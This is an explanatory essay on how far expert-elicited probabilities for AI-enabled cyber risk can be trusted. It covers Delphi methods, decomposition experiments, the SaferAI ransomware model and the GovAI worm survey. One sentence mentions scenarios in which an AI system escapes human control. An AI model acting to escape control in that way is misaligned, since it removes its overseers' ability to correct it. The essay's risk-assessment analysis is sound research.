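# Expert elicitation for cyber and AI risk: how far the resulting probabilities can be trusted

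## What expert elicitation is and what would make its results valid

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities, or ranges of values, from several specialists about a quantity that nobody can measure directly. The result is a probability distribution, which shows the values the quantity might take and how likely each is. Statisticians call this distribution subjective because it expresses somebody's knowledge, but *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) says people should still make such judgements as carefully and scientifically as they can. Analysts have used elicitation for reactor accidents, volcanic eruptions, dike failures and the toxicity of chemicals. Since 2025 researchers have also used it to estimate how much AI adds to cyber risk and how likely AI catastrophes are. The main cyber example is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks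 Due to AI Misuse* (2025). For that paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment.

Expert elicitation is useful when theories and measurements bear on a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, point out that nobody needs a panel for the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and that no panel can help with the existence of God, since nobody is an expert on it in the relevant sense. The lethal dose of a poison for humans is a suitable question, because toxicologists do not test it on people but have data from other species. So is the spread of a toxic cloud 50 kilometres from its source, which nobody can practically measure, though the spread at one kilometre is measurable. AI-assisted cybercrime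 looks like a problem of this type. There are records of past attacks and test scores for AI systems, but nobody can measure how much more damage criminals will do with a better system. Estimating that damage from test scores is arguably a much larger extrapolation than estimating a cloud's spread at 50 kilometres from its spread at one.

### From Delphi to reactor safety

The oldest well-known procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed its central feature, repeated rounds with controlled feedback, in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave the aim as the most reliable consensus of opinion that a group of experts could provide. By the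 end of the 1960s, there was less emphasis on consensus. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) listed anonymous answers, feedback between rounds, and a group answer that the organisers compute as a statistic of the final individual answers, so the experts don't have to agree. The IDEA protocol, the modified Delphi that Murray and colleagues followed, keeps that last feature.

In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974), a researcher at RAND, where Delphi was developed, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaire techniques in its place. His criticism is still a fair one to raise about any elicitation, because repeated rounds and feedback can bring a group to a single answer whether or not its members know anything about the question.

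The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 relied heavily on expert judgement for nuclear accident probabilities that no operating record could supply. A review committee criticised it in 1978, chiefly for how it handled the uncertainty in its results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then commissioned a new assessment of five American plants, NUREG-1150, whose analysts built a formal process for eliciting and documenting judgements. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* presents that process as a response to the earlier criticism, and credits it with making possible the comprehensive uncertainty analysis that the 1975 study had lacked. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) gives its principles, among them choosing experts for diversity of opinion, training them to counter known biases, and documenting everything. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), the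 process involved several hundred experts estimating hundreds of parameters over multiple years.

### What a probability means when there is nothing to count

You can estimate the probability that a coin lands heads or a common machine part fails by running many trials and counting the results. Next year will happen only once, so you can't estimate the probability of an event in it this way. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) therefore uses "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. It defines the probability scale with a lottery. If a blindfolded person draws from a basket of well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 is your confidence that the number drawn will be 632 or less. The same probability can then express equal confidence about a horse race that will be run only once.

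Degrees of belief count as probabilities only if they obey the probability rules. An expert who gives a break-in a 30% chance of success must give it a 70% chance of failure, and cannot give a 40% chance to a successful break-in followed by a theft. These rules exclude incoherent answers but allow many coherent ones, and how many is disputed. Kaplan and Garrick follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two rational people with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probabilities. Goossens and Cooke hold that rationality gives no mechanism for bringing two people to the same degrees of belief. The second view is safer to plan around in practice, since real experts never have identical information. It implies that a probability shouldn't be trusted merely because it is coherent and comes from a specialist.

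Many elicitation questions are about a rate, such as the share of ransomware attempts that succeed. An expert answers with an uncertainty range, which is a lower and an upper value and the probability that the true rate lies between them. For example, an expert might be 90% sure that between 10% and 40% of attempts succeed. The 10% and 40% are possible frequencies, and the 90% is the expert's degree of belief about them. One successful attack is almost no evidence for or against such a range, because it could have happened at any rate inside the range and most rates outside it.

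Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A risk is then a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequence. They object to the common shortcut of multiplying likelihood by consequence. By that measure, a certain loss of $10 million equals a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion, but an insurer or government would treat the two differently.

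### Baseline, uplift and benchmarks

Someone deciding whether to release an AI system mostly wants to know how much the system changes the risk. The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers have no useful help from AI, and uplift is the increase over the baseline from access to an AI system. Murray and colleagues compute both from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The baseline is $20 million a year. If AI lets each group make 30 attempts and raises the success rate to 6%, the total becomes $36 million, and the uplift is $16 million.

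The baseline is partly a judgement. Murray and colleagues built theirs from police, government and industry statistics, mostly covering the two or three years before the study, and had a specialist review each model. They assume that any AI the attackers had in that period could not solve even the easiest test task used in the study. They support this by noting that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in one hacking test in May 2024. That would be five tasks out of forty, presumably some of the easier ones, so the result supports their assumption less than it seems to. If the baseline already includes some AI help, the estimated uplift will be too small.

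The hacking test, Cybench, is a benchmark, meaning a standardised set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do. Its forty tasks come from security competitions. A benchmark score does not directly measure the risk of crime, so the experts have to infer it. A companion paper on method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives a typical question. If a certain task is the hardest one that an AI system can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the system could develop a certain piece of malware? The difference between solving the task and developing the malware is called the inference gap, and the panel has to use its judgement to bridge it. The companion paper also briefly notes that scenarios in which an AI system itself escapes human control have no baseline in the usual sense, because there is no AI-free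 version to compare them with.

### Three kinds of missing data

"There is no data" can mean quite different things, and elicitation copes with them unequally.

Elicitation is easiest when AI alters a familiar kind of attack. Criminals already extort small companies with ransomware, for example, so experts can start from the record of past attacks and judge how AI would change them. That record is patchy, because attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. Still, an expert who has handled fifty such incidents has some basis for judging the next one.

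Other attacks are conceivable but have never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of "script kiddies", amateurs who run other people's hacking tools, attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. In the baseline, the number of such attackers and the number of attempts are both zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so an expert cannot express the effect of AI as a doubling or a tenfold rise and has to estimate an absolute number with no record to anchor it. Elicitation can still produce an answer, but it will be less reliable. Dalkey classed expert judgement as "opinion", a broad middle band between well-confirmed knowledge and speculation with little or no evidence behind it. He thought it hard to say how useful "refined speculation" was to a decision-maker. When the questions concern unprecedented attacks, a panel can move from opinion into speculation without noticing.

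Researchers cannot ask a panel about an attack that nobody has thought of, and Murray and colleagues say that such "unknown unknowns" would need a different approach from theirs. The companion paper acknowledges a related weakness, a bias towards historically common scenarios. It argues that novel scenarios probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months, which is reasonable for a forecast made in late 2025 but offers no reassurance about later years.

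Kaplan and Garrick thought that even this gap could be quantified, by adding a scenario called "other" to the list and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. If such events occur at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). Fifty years without an event would have a chance of about 0.7% if the true rate were one a decade and about 95% if it were one in a thousand years, so such a record is strong evidence against the first rate and almost none against the second. The method works for reactors because the event-free years came from similar reactors. For AI-enabled attacks, those years come from a world in which attackers had much weaker systems or none, so their value as evidence is doubtful. Kaplan and Garrick also argue that incompleteness cannot change a decision, since the analysis of every alternative is incomplete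 too. That argument seems weak for a new technology, where one option may well have more unimagined scenarios than the other.

### Four tests of a usable distribution

An expert panel will nearly always produce a probability distribution. That distribution is fit for use if the experts understood the question the same way, their ranges are calibrated on questions with checkable answers, another panel would give a similar answer, and the decision would stay the same across the remaining uncertainty.

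Experts' answers can differ because they understood a question differently, and this is easy to mistake for uncertainty. Goossens and Cooke distinguish uncertainty, which observation removes, from ambiguity, which people remove by agreeing on what the words mean. When organisers leave background conditions unstated, experts assume different ones, which spreads out their answers. Lorenz and Fritz found a case of this when they put the ransomware questions from the human panel to panels of language models. The two sets of estimates differed systematically, and the written reasons showed that the cause was an ambiguity about what the question took as given. After they restated the question and ran it again, the estimates became consistent. They could not have found the cause from the numbers alone, so this test depends on experts writing down their reasons. It would also miss a misreading shared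 by every panel, because there would be no gap to investigate.

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities experts state and how often their claims turn out true. For example, organisers could test it by asking three experts for 90% ranges for the same twenty quantities and then looking up the answers.

| Expert | Typical range | True values inside, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% to 40% | 18 |
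| B | 20% to 25% | 10 |
| C | 1% to 95% | 19 |

A calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss the true value about two times in twenty, as A's do. B's miss ten times, which would happen to a calibrated expert about seven times in a million, so B's ranges are far too narrow. C's record is consistent with good calibration, but C's ranges are too wide to be of much use to the organisers. Narrower ranges are more informative, but informativeness has value only if the expert is also calibrated. B is the most informative of the three experts and also the most misleading, so A is the one to rely on.

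The twenty quantities cannot include the one the panel is asked to estimate, because its value is unknown. Organisers use seed questions, whose answers they know or soon will, and assume that performance on these carries over to the target question. Goossens and Cooke call this a fundamental assumption of their method. It is easier to defend for plume spread, where experts can be tested on the same cloud closer to its source, than for the effect of a future AI system on criminals.

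Dalkey treated agreement between panels as the counterpart of reproducibility in a laboratory, so another analyst using the same approach with different experts should get a similar result. In his experiments, students answered almanac-type factual questions. He drew pairs of groups at random from the pool of answers and compared their medians over twenty questions. The correlation between the medians rose steadily as the groups got larger. He cautioned that real advisory groups are probably never a random draw from the people who could have served, and this concern applies to AI panels too. Two panels recruited through the same network may agree because they have read the same reports. Murray and colleagues point out in the companion paper that two methods can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement between panels is therefore more informative than agreement, because it shows that the answer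 depended on the choice of panel.

Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on how the estimate will be used. Kaplan and Garrick insist that the purpose of a risk analysis is always to inform a decision, in which costs and benefits also count. Suppose a developer will hold back a system if it adds more than $100 million a year in expected damage. The developer can act on a range from $300 million to $5 billion, despite its width, because every value in it leads to the same choice. A range from $60 million to $150 million is much narrower but includes the threshold, so the developer needs either better evidence or a rule, fixed beforehand, for such cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this time, and offer them mainly so that other experts can find the particular number they disagree with.

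## Deciding what to ask: the whole risk or its parts

Before choosing a panel, the organisers have to decide what to ask it. To estimate next year's damage from AI-assisted ransomware, for example, they can ask for the total directly, given a particular AI system. Or they can ask separately about attackers, attempts, success and damage, the four factors that Murray and colleagues use, and multiply the answers. Murray and colleagues also broke the chance of success down into the successive steps of an attack.

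Splitting a risk into parts makes each question small enough for one person to think through. AI might bring in new criminals by making the work easier for beginners, or let existing ones work faster, and an expert who gives a single figure may think of only one of these effects. Small questions are also closer to the tests of AI systems, which mostly measure narrow skills. If two experts' totals differ tenfold, the organisers can find the factor that causes the difference, which they couldn't do from the totals alone.

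Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a risk into parts has drawbacks. Experts often know how frequently a step succeeds but cannot list every way of doing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group breaks into a network through fake emails 10% of the time, through stolen passwords 8% of the time, and through routes nobody on the panel thought of 7% of the time. If the routes are independent, the group gets in about 23% of the time. A model with only the two listed routes gives 17%, while an expert who remembers how often such groups have succeeded may come closer. Experts may also picture different attacks. If one imagines a fake email at the first step and another a stolen password, their answers about the next step refer to different break-ins, and the product of all the answers may correspond to an attack that none of them had in mind.

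Their working rule is to keep splitting an attack into steps until an expert can estimate each one and the model covers every way AI might help. They leave out steps that an attack could do without, and steps that would fail only for reasons the model already counts. They also stop splitting a step when records show how often it succeeds but not how attackers manage it. That seems right, since experts can use a record only if the question matches what was recorded.

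### What the experiments found

Forecasting researchers tested splitting questions into parts long before anyone applied the method to AI. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either directly or in parts. One question was how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. Splitting improved people's answers, especially on questions they knew little about.

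MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting a question into parts helps when it lets people avoid very large numbers, which they have a poor feel for, but does little for people who already have a fair idea of the answer. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper, gave them questions with answers in almanacs and fact books, and scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was.

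Splitting the question into parts did better on five of the six questions with large answers. Direct guesses at the yearly number of American car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and split guesses by a factor of less than two. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the overall gain as roughly 20-fold, which is generous because they subtracted one error factor from the other for each question and took the median difference. Dividing one by the other gives a typical gain of three- or fourfold.

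Splitting made the estimates worse on three of the four questions with small answers. Direct guesses at the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States were wrong by a factor of about 5, and guesses built up from parts were wrong by a factor of about 47. People's guesses about the parts of this question varied as much as their guesses about the whole, so splitting replaced one uncertain guess with several equally uncertain ones.

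A total in billions of dollars is also hard to check by eye. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that the 1975 paper misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and that other papers later cited the wrong number without questioning it.

They would prefer to split a question only when the total is hard to estimate, people know the parts relatively better than the total, and errors in the parts do not all go in the same direction. The damage from AI-assisted crime is certainly hard to estimate, but it is less clear that experts know the parts better. They have records of how often ransomware attacks succeed, but hardly any evidence about how many people would take up the crime if it became easier.

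The condition about errors is the most doubtful one for AI. An expert who overrates an AI system will probably overrate its effect on attempts, success and damage alike. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. With four such factors, the product is more than double the true value. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors, and suggests segmentation as an alternative. An organiser could ask for the damage to small firms, hospitals and banks separately and add the answers. If every answer were 20% too high, the total would be only 20% too high. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for how random errors in the parts affect the whole, so an organiser could compare the two approaches before choosing one.

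*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) is closer to crime than studies using almanac questions are, because its respondents forecast what an adversary would do. They gave a direct probability first and component judgements afterwards, which the researchers combined in four ways. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. Forecasts from one of the four formulas scored worse, on the whole, than the direct ones. Recombining improved the average score where it reduced the scatter among less knowledgeable respondents. The same answers can therefore produce better or worse forecasts depending on which formula the organiser chooses.

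### The argument over AI risk models

In 2026 a commenter on an online forum challenged the ransomware model, guessing that cybersecurity experts would do better if the organisers described the AI system in full and asked directly for the annual damage. Jakub Krys replied for SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues work.

The commenter's main objection was that multiplying fixed factors leaves out the considerations that matter most. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will attempt it. If losses mount, victims will spend more on defence and governments may step in. An expert who estimates the total risk directly can allow for these changes, at least roughly, but a multiplication leaves them out unless somebody builds them in. Krys agreed that the biggest drawback of these models is probably that they are static, but doubted that experts would do better if they had to account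 for the changes in their heads.

Krys argued that experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and easier to agree on. This is weak evidence, because experts can find a question easy to answer and still answer it inaccurately. The commenter had a better reply to the point about agreement. If experts agree on every part but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement inside a model they chose themselves.

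Krys answered that people who disagree about a total may be imagining different scenarios, and that narrow questions help separate this confusion from real disagreement. This is a fair point, but narrow questions can be ambiguous too, and an ambiguity in the ransomware questions changed the answers. Krys also acknowledged that organisers might want experts to bring their own interpretations, because an average over them would cover more of the possibilities. SaferAI had not compared the two approaches on the same risk because it lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

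### A survey that asked both ways

Halstead and Righetti (2026) did make such a comparison in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. They focused on worms that destroy or lock data on a large scale, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and they ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute.

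They invited 33 people and paid them about $700 on average. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 21 people replied. Eight were cybersecurity experts and 13 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. In the second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 17 replied, again including 13 superforecasters but only four experts. An expert median from the second wave is therefore the midpoint between the middle two experts' answers.

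Respondents estimated the risk twice, once assuming that AI improved no further and once under a scenario called Elite Exploit Uplift. An elite exploit is attack code powerful enough to drive such a worm. In the scenario, a study from the end of 2025 has found that a quarter of lone hackers with moderate skills can write such code if they have the most advanced AI models and work on it full-time for three months. By default, respondents were also to assume that developers had released the models openly and without safeguards.

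For the split estimate, Halstead and Righetti sorted attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the strongest states. Respondents judged how likely each class was to be able to launch a worm within a year, and how likely it was that at least one member would be willing to. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an attack from that class. If two classes had chances of 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Halstead and Righetti then multiplied the chance of at least one attack by their own range for the damage. Its upper end is $150 billion, and its lower end is $10 billion in one part of their report and $1 billion in another. They counted only the first worm of the year, because it would change the odds of any that followed.

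On this method the scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage. Respondents also answered two direct questions.

| Direct question about 2026 | Respondent | No further AI progress | Under the scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | Median expert | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| | Median superforecaster | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
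| Expected damage from all worms | Median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| | Median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

Halstead and Righetti conclude that the scenario makes the risk roughly three to five times as large. The agreement between the ratios is reassuring, but the dollar figures agree much less well. The direct question about total damage implies that the scenario adds $52 billion a year for the median expert and $23 billion for the median superforecaster, both well above the split estimate. Some of the gap arises because the direct question counts every worm and the split estimate counts only the first, but this probably doesn't explain much of it if one or two large attacks cause most of the damage.

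They find the direct figures for the year without AI progress implausible too, because they are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. The elicitation method may explain the excess. Respondents assigned probabilities to bands of damage, and the expected value was the sum of each probability multiplied by the damage in its band. The median expert put 0.095% on damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If $3 trillion is typical of that band, it adds nearly $3 billion a year to the expected value, about three times the historical average for all such worms. Few people can tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but here the difference changes the expected value by billions of dollars. Respondents could correct the calculated total, but doing so also requires a feel for very large numbers.

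The direct question about probability seems to have worked better. One worm caused about $10 billion of damage in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, which is a rate of 6% a year, close to the superforecasters' estimate of 5%. Asking directly may therefore be a reasonable way to estimate the chance of a well-defined event, but a poor way to estimate an expected loss that depends on extremes.

### Where the respondents split

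The split questions showed disagreements that were not visible in the totals. The authors, the median expert and the median superforecaster all put the chance that at least one lone hacker would be willing to launch a destructive worm at 85% or more. For organised groups and states, the medians were far apart.

| Second-wave question | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
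| Would a team of 10 experienced hackers be willing? | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Would a 100-strong state-level team be willing? | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Would a 1,000-strong state-level team be willing? | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| Could a team of 10 experienced hackers develop an elite exploit? | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| Could a 100-strong state-level team? | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| Could a 1,000-strong state-level team? | 95% | 94% | 95% |

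For the strongest states, the chance of launching such a worm is nearly the same as their willingness to do so, because Halstead and Righetti's estimate and both groups' medians make it very likely that these states can build one. That chance is about a third a year on the experts' medians, 5% on the superforecasters' and 3% on Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. The experts' direct answers in the first wave imply only about 12% for all attackers together, but that figure covers only worms that do at least $10 billion of damage. The experts' two figures are consistent if roughly a third of worms are that damaging. The experts weren't asked whether they thought this, because Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figures themselves.

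Individual estimates varied even more than the medians. Some experts gave the middling states a 1% to 5% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, and several others gave them more than 50%. Defenders could act on this information, since those who fear criminal groups will want different precautions from those who fear states, even if both expect the same total damage.

The survey also shows how easily the wording of a small question can go wrong. Respondents judged the chance that a randomly selected member of a class could develop an elite exploit. The median superforecaster said 0.5% for individual professional hackers, a class that respondents thought had between 10,000 and 100,000 members. Read literally, this means that 50 to 500 people could already do it. In the risk model, Halstead and Righetti assume for simplicity that all members of a class are equally capable, so the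 same 0.5% means a 1-in-200 chance that the whole class can do it and a 199-in-200 chance that nobody can. They acknowledge a related fault, that willingness depends on how many actors a class contains, and say that in retrospect a separate question about numbers might have been better.

### Separating what AI can do from what harm follows

An expert who gives a single figure for next year's damage is making two judgements at once, one about how capable AI will become and one about what attackers would do with it. A conditional question, of the form "if a model can do X, how likely is Y?", leaves only the judgement about harm. Organisers can ask about the capability separately and put the two together:

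P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm, given the capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm, without it)

The superforecasters put the chance of a $10 billion worm at 15% if AI reaches the capability in time and 5% if it doesn't. If the chance of reaching it is 10%, the overall chance of such a worm is 6%. If the chance of reaching it rises to 60%, the overall chance becomes 11%. News about AI progress changes only the capability forecast, so the organisers don't have to ask the panel about harm again each time a new model appears. They can also put each question to people with the relevant expertise.

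Murray and colleagues use the same form for the ransomware panel, with a benchmark task as the condition. They count a task as the hardest an AI system can solve if the system solves it and easier tasks more than nine times out of ten, and mostly fails on harder ones. Without that definition, one expert might picture a system that solved the task once by luck, and another might picture one that always solves it.

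Conditional questions have a weakness of their own, because the condition is also evidence about other things. If a study found that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop elite exploits with AI, one would expect criminal groups and states to have become more capable too. Some of Halstead and Righetti's respondents pointed this out, so their answers cover more than the damage done by newly capable lone hackers. An organiser who wants to estimate only that damage has to tell the panel what else to hold fixed.

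In the first wave, respondents also forecast when AI would reach the capability. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the report's summary, though the body of the report gives 2032 and 2030. In April 2026, less than a year after the forecasts, Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos, which produced working attack code 181 times when given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had tested earlier, did so twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now say that both forecasts appear conservative.

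They do not say that AI has met the bar, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they find it difficult to rule out that such a release would meet it. The timing question is ambiguous on this point, since a respondent who expected the ability to exist inside a laboratory in 2026 and to reach ordinary hackers in 2029 could have named either year. Nobody has run the study that the scenario describes, so there is no exact date to compare with the forecasts. A median date also leaves a 50% chance of an earlier arrival, so a respondent with a wide spread of dates would not have been badly wrong. Still, both groups seem to have erred in the same direction by several years, which is a reason to distrust panels on the pace of AI.

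Respondents estimated harm on the assumption that the capability had arrived, so the failure of the timing forecasts doesn't invalidate their estimates. But the estimates refer to the world of 2026. If the capability spreads later, after defenders have used similar systems to find and repair flaws, the estimates may no longer apply.

### What a question has to settle

To keep experts from assuming different conditions, a question about AI and crime should settle at least six things.

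| Item | What to specify | The worm survey |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Skill, resources and number, and whether the question is about a typical actor or at least one of many | Hackers in the scenario are moderately skilled and work alone, but their number is not a separate factor |
| Target | The kind of victim or system | Widely used software, on more than 10 million systems |
| Defences | Today's defences, or defences that improve with AI | The split estimate assumes no benefit to defenders |
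| Time allowed | How long the attacker works, and the period over which harm counts | Three months of work, with damage counted over a year |
| Access to the model | Open release or access through a company, and with what safeguards | Open release without safeguards |
| Unit of harm | Money or lives, one event or a yearly total, and which costs to include | Economic damage in dollars, from the first worm in one estimate and all worms in another |

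In the first wave of their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked respondents to judge attackers' ability and willingness over three months, although the survey was meant to estimate an annual risk. They extended the period to 12 months for the second wave. Anyone who multiplied the three-month answers by four would be assuming that an attacker who can't do something in three months has a fresh, independent chance every quarter, which is unlikely for a difficult technical task.

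Defences may also explain some of the difference between the split and direct estimates. Halstead and Righetti left defenders' gains out of the split estimate, while several respondents to the direct questions wrote about a period in which attackers would be ahead of defenders. These respondents may have imagined a less one-sided world than the one modelled.

The answers also depended on who had access to the model. Respondents compared open release with two alternatives, one in which companies keep the model behind safeguards and one in which selected defenders get it four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed strongly about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough. A question that mentions only "an AI system" would mix all these cases.

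### When the baseline is uncertain too

Even a precise question about uplift needs a baseline, and the baseline for cybercrime as a whole is uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 estimates of what cybercrime costs the world each year, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. They differ partly because it is unclear whether to count only crimes that depend on computers, such as hacking, or also those that merely use the internet, such as fraud. Doubtful methods explain some of the remaining variation, and security companies may have a commercial reason to publish high figures.

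GovAI's own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs to businesses, and $100 billion in further spending on defence. The first two figures come from an American academic survey of individuals and a British government survey of businesses, both scaled up to the world. Surveys of victims avoid some of the bias in reported crime, but scaling them up assumes that losses in other countries, relative to the size of the economy, resemble those in Britain and the United States. The total leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations because they are hard to measure.

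Some AI companies have set $100 billion of added damage as a threshold for extra precautions. If the baseline is $500 billion of cybercrime damage, a 20% increase would reach it. Across GovAI's range of baselines, the increase needed runs from 10% at the high end to 100% at the low end. Two experts could therefore agree that AI will raise cybercrime by 20% but disagree about whether it will cross the threshold, only because they assume different baselines. Organisers can avoid this by stating the baseline in the question, or by asking each expert for the baseline as well as the increase.

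They can't count on later events to settle the matter. According to GovAI, cybercrime data are too incomplete for anyone to detect an incremental AI-driven rise directly, even after it has happened.

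## Choosing the panel: domain experts, forecasters and the shortage of people who know both fields

Few people have all the skills needed to estimate how much an AI system would help a ransomware gang. The task requires knowing how attacks work, knowing what AI systems can do, and being able to express a degree of belief as a number. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people and ended up with nine, and they list the small pool of people who know both AI and cybersecurity as a limitation of their study.

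Almost any panel will therefore include people who lack part of the necessary knowledge. Each gap tends to produce a particular kind of error, which matters more than if it only made their answers more scattered.

### How gaps in knowledge distort the answers

Security specialists who know little about AI may judge a test task by how hard it would be for a person. Different tasks are hard for AI systems, because a system may have learned from thousands of published solutions to a puzzle that most security professionals have never tried. The difference came up in the pilot for the ransomware study. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a small panel for the chance that a criminal group could create malware, given the hardest task from the Cybench hacking test that its AI system could solve. The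 organisers told the panel to assume a 25% chance without AI.

In one task, the system had to bypass a short Python program's restrictions on its input. One expert gave 40%, less than for an easier task, because so much has been written about such tricks that solving this task is weak evidence of a system's other abilities. Another panellist started at 50%, reasoning that a person might well fail the task without careful thought. The same panellist gave 60% for a harder task, but admitted not understanding every step of the solution. The organisers had invited these people because they knew both AI and cybersecurity, so ordinary security specialists would probably find such questions even harder.

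Knowledge of AI also goes out of date. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters on how large language models (the systems behind chatbots) might affect the risk of epidemics. The median expert thought that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched expert teams on a virology problem-solving test. In July 2025 the institute reported that AI had already crossed a threshold that most of the experts had not expected it to reach before 2030. Their judgement of the danger may still be sound, but their forecasts of AI progress were wrong by years, as those of the respondents to the worm survey seem to have been.

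AI specialists are more likely to go wrong about the attack. They know that a system can find a flaw in a program, but may not know how often a break-in fails afterwards because the malware sets off an alarm or the victim restores everything from backups. Some of the pilot's panellists similarly argued that test tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware development means handling many connected problems at once, so success on the test adds little. Someone who has never watched an attack fail will tend to leave out these obstacles and estimate too high. An AI specialist can also estimate too low by imagining every gang as a team of expert hackers. Other panellists in the pilot thought many criminal groups have quite limited technical skills, which gives a capable AI system a lot of room to help.

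Either kind of specialist may also be bad at probabilities. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1% a year and the years are independent. The chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe people who add the yearly figures and get 100%, and others who average them and get 1%. Some people instead judge how aggressive a country is and turn that impression into a number, so their answer is nearly the same for five years as for 25. A security specialist could easily make the same mistake when judging a notorious ransomware gang.

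### Experience, reputation and accuracy

Organisers usually pick experts by experience, publications and reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether these predict accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, animal and plant health and related fields. After brief introductions, participants rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on factual questions about their subject. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them, and experienced people generally got higher ratings. Everyone then answered five to ten questions, whose answers the organisers had taken from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases.

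The ratings predicted accuracy poorly. The correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the group discussed the questions, and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. A negative correlation means that highly rated people made smaller errors. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate people is to test them.

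The evidence against reputation is a little weaker than that. After discussion, the correlation was negative in five of the six workshops, though only barely in one of them. With 13 to 25 people in a workshop and at most ten questions, a modest advantage for respected experts could easily have gone undetected. But a modest advantage is a bad reason to rely on one eminent person, because the group's average answer was about as good as its most highly regarded member's or better in five workshops, and only slightly worse in the sixth. Burgman later said in the University of Melbourne's *Harnessing the power of experts* that five groups working independently in an experiment with US intelligence had all found that the usual signs of expertise didn't predict performance.

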